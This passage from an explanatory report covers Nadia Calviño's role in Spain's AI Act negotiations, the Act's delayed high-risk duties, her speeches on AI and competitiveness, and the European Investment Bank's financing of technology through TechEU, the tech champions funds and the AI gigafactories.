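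Calviño was Artigas's minister for most of the presidency, from 1 July to 21 November, and so had political responsibility for the early rounds. Artigas had been working under Escrivá for ten days when the ambassadors approved the revised mandate. Calviño did not negotiate the final text; on 7 and 8 December, while Artigas was in the trilogue, she was chairing the EU finance ministers' talks on public debt rules.

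Spain's influence was also limited, because the presidency proposes compromises and decides when to push for a deal but can't outvote the other governments. Artigas deserves credit for negotiating an agreement that the ambassadors of all 27 governments supported in February 2024. The ministry's later statement that Spain "decisively pushed" for the Act is reasonable if it refers to the negotiations, but the Commission and Parliament had shaped most of the content before Spain took over the presidency.

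### Objections to the deal

Human rights groups thought the police exceptions were far too wide. Amnesty International called the lack of a full ban on facial recognition a missed opportunity and a bad precedent for other countries. One worry is that a camera network built to find terrorists can easily serve other purposes later, and people may avoid protests if they think the police can identify everyone there.

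Defenders of the deal reply that the Act doesn't authorise any police force to use live facial recognition. A country has to pass its own law first, and it may set stricter limits or allow no use at all. Before the Act, no EU law specifically banned the practice. These points make a fair case that the deal was an improvement, but the worry remains because a government that wants to use live facial recognition now has a list of purposes the EU has already accepted.

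Technology companies had the opposite complaint. Their trade association, DigitalEurope, said the late rules on foundation models had overturned the principle of regulating uses instead of technology. But Commission president Ursula von der Leyen welcomed the deal and said it would foster responsible innovation by "focusing regulation on identifiable risks", according to EEAS's *Commission welcomes political agreement on Artificial Intelligence Act*.

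A good answer to DigitalEurope is that a small company building a hiring tool on someone else's language model can't inspect the training data or fix the model's faults. If the law regulated only the final use, that company would carry all the responsibility with little of the information. So some duties for model developers make sense even to people who care only about uses.

Industry's worries about the compliance burden have proved more justified. In 2026 the EU conceded that this burden was "heavier than expected", largely because the technical standards and the national authorities were late.

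### The Act now

The EU responded by postponing the high-risk duties. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of these duties were due to start. They were delayed by 16 months for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and by a year for AI in regulated products such as lifts and toys. The EU also postponed the deadline for national sandboxes by a year, according to EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a Council press release.

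The rest of the Act largely kept to its timetable. ComplexDiscovery, a trade publication, noted that the general application date was still 2 August 2026 and that the Commission's full enforcement role would still begin that day.

| Date | What applies |
| --- | --- |
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including transparency duties such as disclosing deepfakes |
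| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI that produces sexual images of real people without consent or child sexual abuse material; marking of AI-generated content by systems released before August 2026 |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for national sandboxes |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment, education and credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products |

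The delay makes Spain's guides more useful, because companies now have about a year to work through them before the first high-risk duties begin. It also gives Spain more time to pass its own AI law, which would allow new sandboxes. The 2023 decree could last at most three years, so it expired by November 2026.

The delay means that people who apply for jobs or loans will wait longer for protection, and some systems may never have to comply. The high-risk rules cover a system already on the market before the start date only if its design later changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. If the invented company in Valencia sells its hiring tool to private employers before 2 December 2027 and does not significantly change the design afterwards, it will never have to meet the requirements it practised in the sandbox.

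## What has Calviño said about AI, and what does the EIB finance?

Calviño has mostly described AI as an economic opportunity that needs rules people can trust. As president of the EIB, she can also support AI through the bank's financing. The EIB and its subsidiary for smaller firms, the European Investment Fund (EIF), aim to attract 250 billion euros of investment in European technology by 2027. AI is one of nine fields that share the money, and in June 2026 the EIB Group was still assessing its biggest AI projects.

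### From "humanist digitalisation" to business opportunity

At the launch of ENIA in December 2020, Calviño said the strategy should speed up the development of AI and its spread through companies and society. Atalayar's *The development of Artificial Intelligence will have 600 million euros* reported that she wanted this done within an ethical and legal framework that protected individual and collective rights, "promoting humanist digitalisation that places people at the centre". She also said the work had to involve all public bodies, the private sector and "social agents", which in Spain mainly means unions and employers' associations.

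By 2025 Calviño's emphasis had shifted to AI's opportunities. At that year's Journée de l'Économie, a business conference in Luxembourg, she acknowledged the discussion of threats but called AI "an incredible opportunity from a business point of view". She thought the media paid too much attention to chatbots and too little to the AI already at work in factories, energy and healthcare. Her main example was OroraTech, a Munich company backed by the EIF. It trained AI on satellite temperature data to predict where wildfires will start and how they will spread, which gives firefighters more time.

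The audience probably explains part of the change, since a minister launching a national strategy has to address everyone, while a banker at a business conference mostly addresses companies. Calviño still touched on the older theme at a science forum in Barcelona in March 2026, where she picked up a remark about collective intelligence and said that "what we need is wisdom", not so much artificial intelligence, though she didn't connect this to any policy. Sky TG24's *Calviño (BEI): 'Il mondo chiede più Europa, non meno'* (2026), an interview she gave at the UN General Assembly that September, covers how Europe invests in climate, AI and international cooperation.

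### The case for one European law

Calviño also defended the AI Act in the Luxembourg speech. She argued that in older industries the EU has to harmonise 27 national markets that already have their own rules and established companies, whereas AI is a new market, so Europe could start with one law. She added that new technologies "sooner or later" face a lack of public trust, and that companies and citizens both need certainty about how developers handle data and security. She said the rules should only control uses that create risks for the economy, security or society, so that start-ups can grow.

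The single-market argument is the strongest of these, because a small company that sells a hiring tool in six countries is better off with one list of requirements than with six. But countries may still apply the same law differently, as the lower fines in Spain's bill suggest.

Her account of risk-based control also leaves out the Act's duties for general-purpose models, which don't depend on how anyone uses them.

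She then said Europe needs integration, investment and simplification. For AI, integration means getting the technology into existing companies and joining national capital markets, so that savings in one country can finance a start-up in another. Calviño repeated these points in Madrid in June 2025 and added alliances with other parts of the world.

Calviño welcomed the European Commission's "omnibus" simplification proposals of early 2025 as a first step in the right direction. They mainly concerned sustainability reporting and EU investment programmes. The Commission did not propose amending the AI Act until November that year, so her welcome does not show that she supported delaying the Act's high-risk duties. In five speeches between January and June 2026, she did not mention the Act or its delay.

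Calviño's most specific request on rules concerned the planned "28th regime" for company law, which would give firms one set of EU-wide rules as an alternative to the 27 national systems. She told bankers in January 2026 that her message to the responsible commissioner was "be bold, be ambitious".

### Does regulation help Europe compete?

Calviño cites the 2024 report on European competitiveness by Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, in support of her three priorities. But the report also criticised the number and overlap of EU digital laws and the burden they place on young technology companies, citing the AI Act's extra duties for the largest models as one example. Draghi and Calviño agree that differences between countries hold companies back, but it is much less clear whether they agree that a demanding common law is an advantage.

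The figures Calviño gave in Luxembourg come from the EIB's annual investment survey, in which 60% of exporting EU firms and 74% of the most innovative ones said differing national rules were a barrier to selling in another EU country. This supports having one rulebook, but it doesn't show whether a strict rulebook would work better than a light one. She also said that red tape accounts for more than 3% of companies' costs, which, if anything, supports a light one.

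A later edition of the survey covered nearly 13,000 firms in the EU and the United States. At the EIB Group Forum in March 2026, Calviño said it showed European companies adopting new technologies such as AI at a similar rate to American ones. That is evidence against the idea that EU rules have deterred companies from using AI. But it gives little support to her argument about trust, because American companies adopted AI at a similar rate without a comparable federal law. The survey also can't measure the effect of the Act's high-risk duties, because they don't apply yet.

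Europe is much further behind in financing the companies that build new technology. Investors put about 15 billion euros a year into late-stage venture capital in Europe, against 85 billion in the United States, according to EIF's *European Tech Champions Initiative* (2026). Calviño attributes the gap to Europe's capital markets being too divided. That fits the timing better than blaming regulation, because European start-ups had trouble raising large sums for decades before the AI Act existed.

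One European law is probably better for companies than 27 different ones. It is an open question whether the AI Act makes Europe more competitive than much lighter rules would.

### Advanced AI and military AI

In seven of her speeches as bank president, Calviño said nothing about catastrophic misuse of AI, people losing control of it, or the dangers of much more capable systems. She gave two of them in 2025, in Luxembourg and Madrid, and five in 2026: to the European Banking Summit, at the presentation of the bank's annual results, at the EIB Group Forum, in Barcelona, and to the bank's governors in June.

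This is weak evidence about what she thinks, because most of the speeches are about finance and several include only a few lines on AI. Other European finance officials do raise the subject. Kyriakos Pierrakakis, who chairs the meetings of eurozone finance ministers, compared AI partly to a "democratised nuclear arms race" and warned that advanced capabilities could reach "potentially malicious individuals", according to The Brussels Times' *EU faces AI reckoning, Eurogroup president warns* (2026). Calviño will have a good opportunity to say more in 2027, when the EIB chairs the network of multilateral development banks, as she has listed AI among the priorities for that year.

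The bank also finances military technology. In March 2025 Calviño announced that the bank would start to fund purely military projects. In June 2026 she told the governors that its financing was backing Harmattan AI, which develops drones, and TYTAN, which develops autonomous interceptors to protect European skies. The AI Act doesn't cover systems made only for military use, so other laws would have to impose the controls on risky uses that she supports. She presents these investments as a defence of democracy, and an interceptor that stops incoming drones is easier to justify than a weapon aimed at people. She doesn't discuss in any of the seven speeches how much control humans should keep over such systems.

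### How the bank finances technology

The EIB raises most of its money by borrowing on financial markets. Its 27 government owners and triple-A credit rating let it borrow cheaply, and it passes the good terms on to clients. It also puts its yearly earnings into reserves, which support further lending, according to EIB's *Powering Europe* (2025), an activity report that puts the group's balance sheet at 600 billion euros. For technology companies it has three main tools:

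- **Loans.** The bank lends directly, often for long periods. It also offers venture debt, which is lending to young companies that may not yet earn enough for an ordinary bank loan.
- **Guarantees.** The EIB Group promises to cover part of a commercial bank's losses if borrowers don't repay. The commercial bank can then lend to firms it would otherwise turn down.
- **Equity.** The EIF puts money into venture capital funds, which buy shares in young companies.

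A deal with Jolt Capital, a technology investor, shows how the equity route works. The EIB committed 260 million euros to a fund that aims to raise 1 billion for AI, cybersecurity, semiconductors and advanced materials, according to DevelopmentAid's *EIB puts €260 million into European deep tech fund*. The bank is the anchor investor, meaning that its early commitment should reassure others, who must supply the remaining 740 million, or about 2.8 euros for each euro from the bank. The fund then buys stakes in companies, and the bank shares the profit if the fund sells them for more than it paid, or the losses if the companies fail.

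The fund's managers choose the companies, so the amount that reaches AI depends on them. The bank often says that it "mobilises" investment. If the fund reaches its target, the bank can count 1 billion euros as mobilised, but some of the other investors might have put their money into European technology anyway.

Guarantees from the EU budget let the bank take more risk, because the budget absorbs part of any losses. Calviño says that each euro of these guarantees leads to 15 euros of total investment, most of it private.

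### TechEU and the tech champions funds

The main programme is TechEU, which the bank launched in June 2025. The EIF describes it as 70 billion euros of the group's own financing over three years. GMT Eight's *EIB Set to Invest €70 Billion in European Tech Through 2027* (2025) divides this into 40 billion in loans, 20 billion in equity and similar investments and 10 billion in guarantees. Calviño hoped it would finance 1,000 European "tech champions" on top of the 3,000 companies the group already supported.

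The table also includes the European Tech Champions Initiative (ETCI), which invests in large venture funds, and the planned AI gigafactories.

| Programme | Public or EIB Group money | Total investment sought | Position |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TechEU, 2025 to 2027 | 70 billion euros | 250 billion | "On track" in March 2026, according to Calviño |
| ETCI, first phase from 2023 | 3.9 billion from the EIB Group and six governments | Funds of at least 1 billion each | 15 such funds and 45 companies supported by June 2026 |
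| ETCI 2.0 | Up to 1.25 billion from the EIB Group, plus government money, within a fund of up to 15 billion | Up to 80 billion | Launched in July 2026, final size due by the end of the year |
| AI gigafactories | Up to 10 billion from the EU and governments | About 30 billion | Bids due in December 2026 and February 2027 |

These totals cover technology as a whole, and the AI part is hard to isolate. In June 2026 the EIB approved 3 billion euros under TechEU to expand broadband and support pharmaceutical research in Germany. In the same round, the EIF's board approved support for funds that focus on AI and other advanced technology. Calviño called TechEU "on track" in March but did not say how much had been signed so far. She did give a figure for innovation in Spain, where the EIB Group provided 2.8 billion euros in 2025 towards almost 9 billion of investment. That is about 3.2 euros of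 investment per euro of financing, slightly below the 3.6 that TechEU needs overall.

ETCI has the clearest results so far. Its funds have supported 12 "unicorns", young companies worth more than 1 billion euros. Its portfolio includes the German translation firm DeepL and Mews, a Dutch maker of hotel software. Spain contributed 1 billion euros from the start, when Calviño was economy minister, and she has said she is particularly proud of the initiative.

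The second phase should support more than 1,500 growing companies through over 100 funds, according to EIF's *Europe launches €80 billion investment alliance to scale up tech leaders* (2026). Private investors such as Santander, BBVA and Danske Bank have joined. The Commission's separate Scaleup Europe Fund is meant to complement it.

Calviño (2026), in *European Investment Bank Group 2025 Annual Results*, said that the EIB Group accounts for about 30% of EU venture debt and that almost a quarter of the venture capital raised by European funds in 2025 came from the EIF. That is an achievement for a public bank, but it also means that European venture funds still depend heavily on public money.

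### The AI gigafactories

AI gigafactories are planned computing centres for training and running advanced AI models. Each should have at least three to four times as many advanced processors as the most powerful of the EU's existing "AI factories", a network of 19 smaller centres. The EIB joined the plan on 4 December 2025 by signing a memorandum with the Commission.

The EIB's confirmed role is to help applicants for AI gigafactories turn their proposals into projects that investors will finance. The European Commission also counts on EIB money as part of the funding. An earlier informal call drew 77 proposals for 60 sites, but the advice is only for "a few mature, well-advanced projects", according to *European Investment Bank (EIB) Project Advisory Support for AI Gigafactories* (2025) from EuroHPC JU, the EU's supercomputing body. Being selective is a sensible use of limited staff, but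 it favours applicants who were already ahead.

The EU and participating governments buy computing time in advance rather than paying for construction directly, which gives each site a guaranteed customer and makes it easier to borrow the rest of the money. According to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, an EU website, under the July 2026 call up to four smaller sites can get 500 million euros each from the EU over two phases, and up to three larger ones can get 1 billion each. That makes 5 billion euros, which national governments match.

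The schedule has slipped several times. Table.Media's *AI Gigafactories* (2025) reported that the tender had been postponed to early 2026, but it did not open until 30 July 2026. The deadline for bids then moved from 12 November to 3 December for the larger sites and 4 February 2027 for the smaller ones, partly because governments needed more time to commit money, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). Sites have up to 18 months from signing their contracts to begin operating, so some may not open until late 2028.

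The Commission presents the gigafactories as a way to reduce Europe's dependence on foreign technology. They would make Europe less dependent on American data centres, but it would still rely on American chips about as much as it does now, since the Commission has signed letters of intent with Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm to secure the hardware.

### Too little, too late?

All of TechEU, spread over nine fields and three years, comes to less than half of what OpenAI had raised. OpenAI's total was 180 billion dollars, or about 157 billion euros, and Anthropic's was 59 billion dollars, according to TechCentral.ie (2026). Mistral, the best-funded European developer of language models, had raised 2.9 billion dollars. When Mistral needed a loan for a data centre near Paris, it borrowed from seven banks, not including the EIB.

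ETCI 2.0 would not close the gap either. The EIF puts the shortfall in late-stage venture capital at 70 billion euros a year. If the hoped-for 80 billion arrived over five years, it would cover less than a quarter of the shortfall.

Harici's *EIB to unveil 15 billion euro tech initiative to scale European startups* quotes Calviño as saying, "We are catching up. Now we need to accelerate." She had argued in Luxembourg that the AI market was still open to newcomers and that technology monopolies "may not last that long". In June 2026 she told the governors that the bank had cut the time it needs for major initiatives such as TechEU to six months. That month, the group's teams were assessing its biggest AI projects so far, including an investment in one of Europe's leading AI companies and a large addition of computing capacity.

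Calviño cited the pandemic when bankers doubted that Europe could catch up in AI. Experts had said a vaccine would take four or five years, but Europeans were getting injections by December 2020. The comparison is encouraging but not very close, because a vaccine that works is still useful if another company develops one too, while an AI developer that reaches today's best performance may find that its rivals have since improved theirs.

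The seriousness of the objection depends on the goal. Hospitals and factories can use AI well without a European OpenAI, and tens of billions of euros could achieve a lot in the industrial uses Calviño prefers to talk about. But that amount looks inadequate for training the world's most advanced models in Europe, which is one of the stated purposes of the gigafactories. The bank may not be able to maintain even its present financing. Calviño warned the governors that without enough guarantees in the next long-term EU budget, the bank would have to reduce its activity and risk-taking.
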